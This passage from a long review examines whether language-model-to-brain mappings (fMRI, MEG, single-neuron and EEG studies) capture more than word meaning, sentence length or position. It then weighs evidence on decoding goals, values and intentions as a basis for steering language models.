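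With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL alone explained only 3.2% of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second. When the regression already included length, position and static embeddings, adding GPT2-XL's activations raised the variance explained from 2.9% to 3.6% in the first and from 4.8% to 5.3% in the second. Anything a steering vector built on this map carries beyond a list of words has to come from that gain of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

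Feghhi and colleagues also found that sentence length and token position explained 98% of an untrained model's predictions of brain activity in one experiment and all of them in the other. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that GPT2-XL with random weights, which has learned no language, predicts brain activity surprisingly well, and they took this as a sign that the model's architecture resembles the brain. But even random weights produce activations that are slightly positive on average, so summing them over the tokens gives a larger total for a longer sentence and thus encodes its length. The random model also labels each token with its position.

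Hadidi and colleagues compared the brain scores of 45 models with the score of two simple features, position and word rate (the number of words per brain response). On the story-listening data, these features outperformed every language model. They accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the electrode recordings and nearly all of the variance it explained in the story data. GPT2-XL explained almost nothing in the story data, however. In Pereira's data, the simple features together with GloVe accounted for over 85% of the variance GPT2-XL explained, and adding GPT2-XL to them significantly improved the prediction in only 3.4% of voxels. Three other trained language models gave similar results.

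Hadidi and colleagues also examined whether word meanings or grammar drive the score, as Kauf and colleagues had. Position and word rate accounted for around 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a representation of grammar explained. Hadidi and colleagues concluded that Pereira's data are not suitable for separating word meanings from grammar. These results weaken Kauf's claim about grammar more than the claim about words, because GloVe still explained a good deal that position and word rate did not.

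However, a position effect may be meaningful. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that only counts words will match that rise whatever causes it. Small datasets also put a large model at a disadvantage, since it has more weights to estimate than a model with five features.

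### How far the criticism reaches

In June 2025, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a preprint of Hadidi's paper in his *Open reviews*. He considered the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. He listed many studies that used contiguous splits and pointed out that Schrimpf's datasets were small and rather odd. For example, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores also appears in a study with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and in another where each participant listened to five hours of stories.

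The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed theoretically interesting connections on the three datasets largely to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published paper is more careful, limiting its conclusions to those datasets and noting that only one of 28 studies using other data had shuffled its splits. Huth and colleagues, for instance, had already controlled for word rate in their 2016 story maps. A builder should therefore check each map rather than assume they all share these faults.

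Nastase also objected that Kauf, Hadidi and their colleagues analysed only the language network, the areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Many voxels elsewhere also respond to the meaning of stories, and Nastase suspected that the chosen areas might be unusually easy to predict from simple features. The restriction matters for intentions and values because it also leaves out the ventral striatum and other deep structures where imaging studies find reward signals. If such an analysis finds only linguistic content, this is partly because it covered only areas that process language.

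### A reanalysis in which every comparison failed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a broader negative result. Jia compared activations from six language models with electrical and magnetic brain recordings from three other datasets. A model had to meet four requirements to count as aligned. Its activations had to predict brain activity better than both a simple baseline and the strongest of several controls. Its pattern of relations to different recording sites had to resemble the pattern found between brains. Removing a linguistic mechanism from the activations, such as how surprising each word is, had to worsen predictions of the matching brain response specifically. The result also had to be reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings themselves.

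None of the 146 final comparisons met any of these requirements, and Jia classified all of them as explained by controls. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes, since 196 of the 414 prediction tests beat the simple baseline, but all 196 lost to the strongest control.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Jia used data and activations that had already been processed, and the largest model has only 1.7 billion parameters. The result may also be weak evidence about good maps. Only 35 of the 414 tests had a positive correlation with brain activity, so most of the maps predicted nothing even before Jia compared them with controls. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 came from a single MEG dataset.

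The controls also make the results harder to interpret. Some were random numbers, but others were the model's own activations after Jia had shuffled the word order or reversed the context. These activations still contain word meanings, so if a model does worse than one of them, the map may well capture word meaning but gain nothing from word order. Jia acknowledges that the controls can absorb real language-related structure. Comparing the model with the strongest of several controls also makes it more likely that a control will do better by chance.

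Jia checked whether the method could detect anything. An artificial signal planted in simulated data met all four requirements. In one dataset, repeated brain recordings resembled each other closely enough to meet the requirement about patterns on all nine measures. In another, recordings from different people failed on all nine, so it isn't surprising that language models fail there too. The study is best read as a warning about accepting raw scores, and it doesn't establish what a map with a solid score would contain.

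### Evidence for more than single words

Other researchers find that maps capture something beyond word meanings. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) used fMRI from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time to study what remains of the alignment between model and brain after removing the contributions of single words and next-word prediction.

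To control for single words, they scrambled the order of the 20 words that a model received. The words stayed the same, so any drop in the brain score had to come from something else. To control for next-word prediction, they trained a copy of each model on other parts of the chapter. They stopped when scrambling harmed this copy's next-word prediction about as much as it harmed the original's. If $A$ is the brain score, the quantity of interest is:

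$$(A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{tuned, scrambled}}) - (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{original, scrambled}})$$

Each bracket cancels the contribution of single words, and subtracting one bracket from the other should cancel the contribution of next-word prediction. The remainder was positive in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, for all three versions of GPT-2 that Merlin and Toneva tested. They suggest that it reflects multi-word information, such as the difference between "Harry throws the broom" and "the broom throws Harry".

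The evidence is suggestive at best. Merlin and Toneva say that statistical significance is hard to reach with eight participants who differ so much from one another, and the effect shrank as the models got larger. The subtraction also works only if brain scores rise in proportion to next-word prediction. Merlin and Toneva cite Schrimpf and colleagues for this, but Hadidi and colleagues could not reproduce that result with contiguous splits. Merlin and Toneva found a correlation of 0.61 in their own data, but with a correlation of that size the cancellation could easily be incomplete.

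In a later study, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva tried to remove the brain-related information from a model and see what else it lost. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary language modelling. At the same time, an added component learned to predict fMRI responses from each model's activations, while the rest of the model learned to make that prediction fail. As a control, they trained other models the same way but with the brain images in the wrong order, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove.

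Merlin and Toneva then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word formation, meaning, discourse and reasoning. The models that had lost their fit to the brain did worse overall, especially on grammar and meaning, even though they were about as good at language modelling. Models they had trained to fit the brain more closely did better in every area than the other retrained models. The results for GPT-2 were weaker. The difference narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* recordings ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on a second set.

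This result is harder to dismiss than a correlation, because Merlin and Toneva changed the model and observed the consequences. If the maps captured only sentence length and the passage of time, removing that information should hardly affect a model's grasp of meaning. But the result fits equally well whether the maps capture only word meanings or something richer, since a model that loses part of its knowledge of words will do worse at most language tasks. It also doesn't show that the brain contributed anything absent from text, because the original models had learned the affected abilities from text alone.

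*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) further supports a real connection between models and brains. The correlations between models and fMRI responses persist after reducing the number of dimensions, so they aren't just a by-product of having thousands of activations to choose from. They also appear with other measures of similarity and are specific to models trained on human language, which makes it less likely that any sufficiently complicated set of numbers would produce them. But they still show only a resemblance in how models and brains process language.

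### The listener's own goals and values

Nearly all of this dispute is about which properties of the text the maps capture. The most sceptical researchers point to length, position and timing. Kauf and colleagues point to the meanings of words, and Merlin and Toneva to meaning that depends on several words together. Even if Merlin and Toneva are right, a map that captures who threw the broom doesn't reveal whether the reader hoped Harry would catch it.

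*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports the finding that comes closest to attitudes. The study used a language model to propose what distinguishes the brain responses that such models explain poorly. Two themes stood out, social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL on material about these themes improved its fit to the brain responses. However, the participants were following stories, so their responses may reflect their understanding of the characters' feelings rather than their own feelings.

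None of these studies measured the participants' own goals or values. To test whether brain activity carries a reader's aim, a researcher could add a column to the regression's $X$ that records the aim, for example 1 when the person is looking for errors and 0 when reading for pleasure, and calculate how much more variance the regression explains. In Pereira's data, this column would contain the same number in every row because the participants had the same task throughout, so it could not explain any variation. A column for how much each reader cared about each passage would vary, but the analyses contain no such ratings. The participants also had no choices to make about what they read, so there was no behaviour for a choice test to predict.

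This limitation extends well beyond Pereira's data. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that experiments comparing models with brains mostly use passive tasks, such as reading and listening to stories, and that relatively few examine how people convey what they intend. The existing maps therefore support only part of the objection to brain-anchored steering. They give good reason to expect that a vector built on them would encode mostly word meanings, along with some nuisance signals such as sentence length, but they can't show whether the recordings also contain any information about the person's aims. Finding that out requires a fixed-words test in which participants have a goal to pursue.

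## Choose a task in which the person has a goal

In passive listening experiments, a person's assigned goal seldom changes, because the instruction to follow the story stays the same throughout. Listeners' private goals probably do change (one becomes absorbed while another waits for the session to end), but the recordings contain no labels showing when this happens.

An aim could affect a voxel in two ways. With $X$ again standing for the features of the stimulus, let $a$ be 0 when the person has one aim and 1 when the person has another:

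$$y_v = Xw_v + a\,b_v + a\,Xd_v + \text{noise}$$

Here $w_v$ describes how voxel $v$ responds to the stimulus under the first aim. $b_v$ is how much the second aim raises or lowers the voxel's overall activity, and $d_v$ is how much it changes the voxel's response to particular things, such as cars. If $a$ never changes, the regression can't estimate $b_v$ or $d_v$. When $a$ is always 1, the estimate of the voxel's baseline includes $b_v$, and the estimate of $w_v$ includes $d_v$. A map from passive listening may therefore include effects of the aim of following a story that can't be separated from effects of the words.

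So failing to find aims in such data is almost no evidence against the strong objection or for it.

### Search the same film for different things

In *Attention during natural vision warps semantic representation across the human brain*, Çukur, Nishimoto and colleagues (2013) estimated something close to $d_v$ by changing what people looked for in the same film. Five men watched 30 minutes of short clips while searching for humans, and the same clips while searching for vehicles. They kept their eyes on a fixed spot and held down a button whenever the target was on screen.

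Raters labelled the objects and actions in every second of film, giving 935 categories in total. The researchers rescaled each voxel's responses to have the same mean and variance in both searches, then fitted a separate encoding model for each search. The rescaling removed $b_v$ and any uniform strengthening of the responses, so any remaining difference had to be a change in what the voxel responded to.

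About 60% of cortical voxels changed in this way. Most of the well-modelled ones shifted towards the target. During the search for humans, brain responses to animals and body parts became more like responses to humans. During the search for vehicles, responses to tools, devices and structures became more like responses to vehicles. The shifts were small in early visual areas and larger further forward in the brain. A few regions, including the precuneus, shifted away from the target.

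These shifts persisted in all five men when Çukur and colleagues analysed only scenes with no humans or vehicles, so they were not merely reactions to spotting the target. Simple visual features don't explain them either. Shifts in responses to features such as orientation accounted for 1.5% of the variance in brain activity, compared with 13.6% for the shifts in responses to categories.

Similar effects appear in other tasks. Shahdloo (2022) reports them for people searching for kinds of action. Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, found that brain responses to animal videos depended on whether people attended to the animals' behaviour or their species group. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* compared passive film-watching with active navigation and found that tuning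 shifted towards objects that mattered for the task, such as cars during navigation. A map fitted to data from passive viewing may therefore describe a person's concept signals poorly once that person has a task.

Çukur's result passes the fixed-words test and counts against the strong objection, since the recordings depend on the viewer's aim as well as on the film. A defender of the objection could reply that attention merely changes perception, so the viewer sees the film in a more human-centred way and the recordings still contain only perceptual content. This reply matters for steering. If a builder subtracts activity during the vehicle search from activity during the human search and maps the difference into a model, the resulting direction might represent only "humans rather than vehicles". That is the content of the aim, which text can easily supply. Nothing in the shift marks that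 content as something the person is trying to find, and someone who feared vehicles might show a similar shift towards them.

### Judge the same object for different purposes

In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021), thirty participants imagined that they had crashed on a desert island and could escape either by lighting a signal fire or by keeping a boat anchored until morning. On the first day they rated how useful 120 everyday items would be for each goal and estimated the items' prices. A wooden chair, for example, is good for burning but poor as an anchor, while a safe is the reverse. The two usefulness ratings were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.12$), and neither correlated strongly with price.

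On the second day, participants imagined using a single item for the current goal in 71% of the scanner trials and chose the more useful of two items in the rest. Their choices followed usefulness for the current goal and were unrelated to price or to usefulness for the other goal.

The same was true of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that many studies associate with value. During choices, its activity rose with how much more useful the chosen item was than the rejected one for the current goal, but not for the other goal. The photographs were the same under both goals, so this signal also passes the fixed-words test and is much harder to describe as perception.

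When participants only imagined using an item, the average level of vmPFC activity did not track usefulness, but the pattern across voxels did. Castegnetti and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares relations between items instead of predicting each voxel. For every pair of items $i$ and $j$, they calculated how dissimilar the two brain patterns were, $1 - r_{ij}$, and checked whether this matched the difference in rated usefulness, $|U_i - U_j|$. The two measures matched in the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the outer side of the frontal lobe.

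They then trained classifiers to separate more useful from less useful items under one goal and tested them under that goal or the other one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Area | Accuracy, same goal | Accuracy, other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Orbitofrontal | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 54.3% | 50.0% |

In the vmPFC, a classifier trained on burning worked equally well on anchoring, so the area seems to represent usefulness in a form that does not depend on the goal. However, the apparent differences between the three areas were not statistically reliable. A vmPFC decoder could show that an item is useful to the person but not what for, which is the opposite of the problem with Çukur's data. A builder would need a separate signal for the goal.

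The accuracies are also barely above chance. If each trial gave the right answer 52% of the time and errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 1,700 trials to be right 95% of the time. The effect is informative about the brain, but it is far too weak to give a usable reading of one person's aims.

Even signals that researchers would normally call value signals may depend on the instruction a person is given. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* describes experiments in which people chose either the best or the worst item from a set. The brain's value network tracked how rewarding the whole set was, but it tracked the chosen item's relative value only by how well that item fitted the instruction. A builder who only asked people to choose the best item could not have separated fit to the instruction from reward.

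### Separate knowing that something is desirable from desiring it

In Castegnetti's study, the experimenters asked participants to imagine that they needed a fire, and participants used what they knew about chairs and safes to pursue that goal. Because the need was imaginary, the study gives better evidence about judging usefulness than about wanting something.

The same gap affects a popular way of describing what words mean. *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (Binder et al., 2016) proposed 65 attributes based on kinds of experience. Many concern the senses, movement, space and time, but the list also includes drives, benefit and harm. People rate how strongly each attribute applies to a word, and the average ratings can serve as features in an encoding model.

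Including "drive" and "benefit" among the features does not enable the encoding model to capture motivation. An average rating depends only on the word, $f(w)$, while how much something is worth to someone also depends on the person, the moment and the goal. "Water" has the same benefit score whether the reader is parched or has just drunk a litre. A map that uses only such scores therefore cannot pass the fixed-words test.

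People can also know that something is desirable without desiring it. A patient with nausea may sincerely rate soup as beneficial and still not want any. Her knowledge of soup's benefits is part of her concept of soup, so a brain signal for that knowledge would be a neural correlate of a concept in the ordinary sense.

The ratings are still useful as a control. If a candidate value signal predicts nothing beyond the words' average benefit and harm scores, it probably reflects common knowledge about what is good for people. A signal that predicts how much a participant wants the item that day, after accounting for those scores, is a better candidate for a value signal. Such a signal is easier to look for when choices have real consequences, for example when hungry participants get to eat the food they choose.

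### Treat personal relevance as more than a label

Average ratings remove differences between people, but recordings from single neurons show that these differences can be large. In *Human medial temporal lobe neurons respond preferentially to personally relevant images*, Viskontas, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2009) studied neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, when hospital patients viewed pictures of people, these neurons were most likely to respond to the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers working with them, followed by celebrities and then strangers.

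One patient's sister is a stranger to another patient, so a response that depends on personal relevance can't come from the photograph alone. This is more evidence against the strong objection, but only weak evidence of a value signal. The researchers were grouped with the patients' families, apparently because they had been in close contact with the patients during the patients' stay, which suggests that acquaintance matters at least as much as affection. The review links the effect to the richer memories that familiar people evoke. A person can also be relevant because the patient dreads seeing them.

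The task a person is doing also affects these neurons. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, people compared pictures to answer a question. Neurons that represented one of the compared concepts became active again during the comparison if the question was about meaning, but this renewed activity did not differ reliably from zero if people only had to judge which picture was brighter. Even a signal for a familiar concept may therefore be absent from a recording if the person has no reason to use that concept in the task.

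### Compare models on a task with feedback

This suggests that comparisons between models and brains may give different results when people have a goal. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 102 adults who spent seven days learning Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words for describing moves in a board game. Participants heard a phrase, saw the matching game piece or move, and judged whether the phrase was grammatical. A tick or a cross then showed whether they were right. The researchers scanned them on the first day and, on the last day, tested them on 144 new items without feedback.

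Yang and colleagues also trained small language models with the same two-layer design on Brocanto2. One learned to predict the next token. Another used the correct labels to learn to classify phrases, as a counterpart to the participants' feedback. A control model learned the same classification by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward that depended on whether its answer was right.

The comparison with the brain again used representational similarity analysis, with controls for phrase length, experimental block and an untrained model. The prediction model explained the most unique variance, even though participants were judging grammar and learning from feedback. It matched the brain better than the other models in eight of twelve brain networks, and its match extended to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The model had never received feedback about right and wrong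 answers, so a good fit in an area known for reward signals does not show that a map has captured reward.

The feedback model was more useful for predicting how individuals would do later, although another model fit the brain better overall. Predictions from first-day behaviour alone correlated with actual scores on the new items at 0.27. Adding the brain information associated with the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the information associated with the prediction model did not help significantly. A builder who selects a map by its average brain score could therefore discard differences between people that matter for personal aims.

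I would not lean too heavily on the feedback model, however.

The difference between the two kinds of brain information was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and an ordinary ridge regression tested on new participants did about equally well with either (0.26 and 0.27). When Yang and colleagues retrained each model ten times from different starting points, the prediction model matched nearly the same brain areas every time. Its brain maps had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.11 for the feedback model.

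The reward model reached about 96% accuracy on the task, yet its activations showed no significant match with brain activity. The participants' brains may still have carried reward signals that this analysis couldn't detect. It compared how phrases relate to one another in the model and in the brain, but a reward response depends on whether the person has just answered correctly, so the same phrase can lead to a tick for one participant and a cross for another. Reward also shaped the model only during training, so its activations for a phrase need not represent reward. A better test would compare brain activity at the moment of feedback with the size of the reward, or with how unexpected it was.

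The human feedback may not have worked mainly as a reward, either. Because there were only two possible answers, a learner who saw a cross could also infer the right one. Yang and colleagues say that their findings constrain the models they tested but don't rule out that reinforcement learning contributes to language learning. The study also couldn't isolate a signal for the participants' aim, because they were trying to judge grammar correctly throughout.

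### Use a model trained on human choices

Centaur is a language model that researchers trained to predict what people choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices. The training counted errors only on the participants' responses, so Centaur had no incentive to get better at completing the instructions. For people it had not seen in training, it gave the choice they actually made a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.)

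Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur's activations also predicted brain activity, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. They used fMRI from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, where the first choice affects which options come next and the second may bring a reward. They recorded Centaur's activations before each choice and after feedback, then used two blocks of scanning to fit a regression from these activations to activity in each brain region of each participant. On the third block, Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama at every layer they compared. The variables of a conventional cognitive model did substantially worse.

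Centaur's advantage over Llama nearly disappeared when five people passively read 1,000 six-word sentences. The difference in correlation was 0.007 across all layers ($p = 0.045$) and was not significant at any single layer. One would expect this if training on choices adds information that matters mainly when people are choosing. But the difference between tasks could also reflect the brain areas analyzed, since the reading analysis covered only the language network and the two-step analysis covered the whole brain.

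Of these studies, the two-step result comes closest to linking a language model with recordings of people pursuing rewards. The source of Centaur's advantage is still unclear. Its activations may track which option a person favours, or they may only better track the stage of the task and whether the person has just received a reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises broader theoretical concerns about inferring that a model shares the mechanisms of human cognition because it reproduces people's behaviour.

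Builders of brain-anchored steering would also need to show that brain recordings add something to written records of behaviour. Centaur learned from such records, so whatever improved its fit to the brain was available without a scanner. If $h$ is the person's history of choices and rewards, $s$ the current options and $b$ the brain signal before the next choice $c$, then $P(c \mid s, h, b)$ has to predict new choices better than $P(c \mid s, h)$, where the second probability comes from a model as good as Centaur. This is much harder than improving on predictions from the stimulus alone.

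## Decode an intention and rule out simpler explanations

In most experiments so far, researchers told participants what to aim for, so brain activity that tracked the aim could also reflect the instruction. Neuroscientists who study intentions often avoid this problem by letting people choose an aim and keep it secret until they act. They can decode these choices, but usually only modestly better than chance, and the decoder may be using something simpler than the intention.

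### A secret choice between adding and subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people with fMRI. Each trial began with the word "select", and the participant silently chose to add or subtract. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, the participant saw four possible answers: the correct sum, the correct difference and two wrong numbers. The answer they picked revealed which task they had chosen. Participants picked a wrong number only about 5% of the time, so they were not pressing buttons at random.

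The researchers trained classifiers on brain activity from the delay, using one small sphere of voxels at a time. The best accuracy was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing, and came from the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Classifiers also did better than chance in several areas on the outer side of the frontal lobes, including part of the frontopolar cortex at the very front of the brain. Once participants started calculating, the classifiers could no longer identify the task from any of these areas, but they could from a medial area further back.

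The screen was identical whichever task people had in mind, so the signal passes the fixed-words test. It also appears to pass the choice test, because it predicted what people did a few seconds later. The answers appeared in random positions, so participants could not prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

The decoder might be detecting words or images rather than an intention, since someone who has decided to subtract may silently repeat "subtract" or picture a minus sign. It might also be detecting lingering activity from the previous task, which would help to predict the next one if people tended to switch. Haynes and colleagues describe the choices as random, but they also report that most trials involved a switch. A builder should therefore check that the brain signal predicts the choice better than the previous choices do. The figure of 71% is also probably too high,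 because it comes from the best of many locations in a small sample.

### Predicting a button press before the person decides

Bode, He and colleagues studied a simpler choice in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011). Participants watched a letter that changed every half second and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. They then reported which letter had been on screen when they became aware of their decision. The researchers were repeating a 2008 experiment by Soon and colleagues with a more powerful scanner. They scanned only the frontopolar cortex and analysed data from 11 people.

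Decoding accuracy first exceeded chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision. Because fMRI lags behind nerve cell activity, the underlying process may have started even earlier. Accuracy at 7.5 seconds was below its peak of 57%, which came just before the decision.

The 57% is the classifier's accuracy on activity patterns that each combine several decisions, not on individual decisions. Participants made about 11 decisions in each five-minute run, and the researchers estimated one pattern for all the left presses in a run and another for all the right presses. Ten runs gave the classifier 20 patterns to label per person. It labelled about 11.4 of them correctly, compared with 10 by guessing. Predicting a single press would probably be harder.

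Even if the figure did apply to single presses, it would provide very little information. Learning the outcome of an evenly balanced choice is worth one bit. A prediction that is right with probability $p$ is worth

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is about 0.014 bits for $p = 0.57$.

### What such a small edge can mean

An accuracy of 57% is equally compatible with a firm early decision that the scanner measures badly and with a slight early bias that it measures well. It therefore doesn't establish that the brain has already decided while the person still thinks the choice is open, which is how some people interpret results like these, according to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*.

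Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) developed an account of the second kind. They wanted to explain the readiness potential, a gradual build-up of electrical activity that EEG shows before spontaneous movements. Researchers had traditionally interpreted it as the brain preparing to move. Schurger and colleagues modelled it as random drift:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - k x_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

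Here $x$ is the activity, $I$ is a constant weak push towards moving, $k$ is how quickly the activity leaks away, and $c\,\xi_t$ is random noise. The person moves when $x$ reaches a threshold. Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it. This selects periods when the noise had drifted upwards, so the average shows a smooth build-up even if the person decided only at the end.

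To test this, Schurger and colleagues interrupted people at random with a click and asked them to press a button as fast as they could. The fastest presses followed a build-up that had begun before the click. This build-up could not have been preparation for a click people did not expect, but their activity might already have drifted close to the threshold. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that people are more likely to act when motor areas are more excitable. Using fMRI, *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* found a slow build-up in sensory and association areas, as well as motor areas, several seconds before spontaneous movements.

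The drift model explains when people move, while Bode and colleagues predicted which button they would press. But the idea extends easily to the second question. Suppose that random activity leans towards left or right, and that its final lean determines the choice. If the lean is normally distributed around zero, and its early and final values have a correlation of $\rho$, the early lean points to the right button with probability

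$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of only 0.22 between the early lean and the final one is enough for 57% accuracy. The two would share about 5% of their variance, and the person could still easily choose either option.

Bode and colleagues doubt that random activity could bias a decision over so many seconds. But Schurger points out in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018) that noise in the nervous system stays correlated over long periods, which makes a lasting bias more plausible. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations could link one choice to the next. They found that the order of choices departed from randomness in only one of 110 runs, but a test on 11 choices would miss a modest tendency to repeat or switch. They also say their study cannot show that frontopolar activity causes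 the decision.

A slight lean towards the left button is not an intention in Bratman's sense, because the person is not yet committed to anything. If the drift account is right, a steering vector built from the earliest predictive activity would encode a bias that the person might never act on.

### Difficulty and timing can pass for content

A decoder may also detect how hard a task is instead of which task the person has in mind. Haynes and colleagues saw no evidence that one task was harder to prepare, because average activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was about the same before adding as before subtracting.

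Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, explain why comparing averages is not enough. Suppose that Anna finds subtraction harder and Ben finds addition harder, and that greater difficulty raises activity in some brain area by one unit. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s activity before subtraction minus their activity before addition, Anna has $d = 1$ and Ben has $d = -1$. Then

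$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |d_i| = 1$$

The ordinary group comparison uses the first quantity and shows no effect. But researchers usually train a separate classifier for each person, and a classifier can use a difference in either direction. If Anna's and Ben's classifiers are each right 70% of the time, the group average is 70%, and the area appears to encode the task.

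Todd and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment on rules that linked stimuli to responses. With a standard decoding analysis, they seemed able to decode the current rule from activity in the prefrontal cortex, but they found no difference in average activity between rules. Individual participants responded faster with one rule than another, although these differences cancelled out across the group. Once the researchers controlled for reaction time, they could no longer decode the rule.

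This doesn't refute Haynes and colleagues, who decoded the choice before the numbers appeared. But someone who struggles with subtraction may prepare for the effort during the delay. An analysis could estimate how each participant's brain activity varies with their speed and accuracy, and remove that variation before decoding. This might also remove some of the intention signal, since a person may be slower with one intention because of what it involves. So if decoding fails after the correction, the intention signal is unproven but may still exist.

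A better solution is to vary difficulty separately from the intention. The experimenter could announce before each choice whether the numbers will be easy or hard, train the decoder on easy trials, and test it on hard ones. A decoder that detects only difficulty should then fail.

### Motor, near-term and long-term intentions

The word "intention" covers states that last for very different lengths of time. A motor intention is an intention to make a particular movement now, such as pressing a button with the left hand. A near-term intention is about what to do in the next few seconds or minutes, such as the plan to subtract. A long-term intention can last for days or years.

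Motor intentions are the easiest to decode. Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, used EEG to tell whether twelve people intended to move their left or right hand, with over 83% accuracy. They could do this in less than a second, both when the participants chose the hand and when a stimulus indicated which to use.

In *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to decode an intention to imagine a movement. An arrow showed ten people which hand they would soon imagine moving, and they had to wait for a second cue before starting. During the wait, a classifier distinguished left from right with 63.1% accuracy in the posterior parietal cortex and 61.9% in the premotor cortex. Decoding from eye position and arm muscle activity was close to chance, so ordinary movements probably don't explain the result.

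But the arrow was on screen throughout the wait, so a decoder could have detected a left-pointing arrow, or attention to the left, instead of an intention about the left hand. Ruiz and colleagues correctly argue that merely anticipating the next cue could not explain a difference between left and right, but the arrow still could. Using coloured dots instead, and regularly changing which colour meant which hand, would rule out the arrow as an explanation.

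Near-term intentions can be hard to separate from the beliefs behind them. In *Covert Intention to Answer "Yes" or "No" Can Be Decoded*, Choi and Kim (2019) used EEG to distinguish silent "yes" and "no" answers to questions about the participants themselves, with about 86% accuracy. Someone who silently answers "yes" to a question about herself usually believes the answer is yes. To separate the intended answer from the belief, the experimenter could ask people to prepare a lie on half the trials.

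It is also unclear where the brain stores the content of near-term intentions. Gilbert (2011), in *Decoding the content of delayed intentions*, studied people who had to remember to do something later. The frontopolar cortex was more active while they held such an intention, but Gilbert could decode what they intended only from areas further back. The frontopolar cortex may therefore help maintain an intention without storing its content. Haynes and colleagues found a similar separation, with overall activity during the delay rising in an area further forward than the medial area from which they decoded the task. However, they could also decode the task from another part of the frontopolar cortex, and Bode and colleagues could decode upcoming button presses there, so the evidence conflicts.

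Even if researchers find the right area, a decoder trained in one context may not work in another. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* reports that a classifier could decode intended actions when it was trained and tested in the same context. The classifier still worked when people had a different reason for the same action, but it failed in a different context. In all but one of the conditions tested, statistical tests gave weak to moderate evidence against any signal that stays the same across contexts.

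The decoder worked across reasons, which suggests that it did not simply detect why people chose an action. Its failure across contexts is a serious problem for steering, because a language model constantly faces new situations, and a vector based on an intention in one laboratory task may not represent that intention in another. This failure would also count as failing the changed-words test.

None of these studies decoded a long-term intention. The longest delay in the experiment by Haynes and colleagues was under 11 seconds. Ruiz and colleagues give the example of planning a holiday today and taking it several days later. Someone with such a plan spends most of the time in between asleep or thinking about other things, so a scanner could probably detect the plan only when something brings it to mind. The researcher would then have to distinguish intending to take the holiday from merely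 thinking about it, which is harder than distinguishing one holiday from another.

### Attempting a word and only imagining it

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest fixed-words test so far. The researchers recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with paralysis who had lost most or all of their speech to a stroke or to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The participants tried to say seven one-syllable words aloud, imagined saying or hearing them, listened to them, and read them silently. The words shared no speech sounds. They also took similar times to say, so a decoder could not easily tell them apart by duration.

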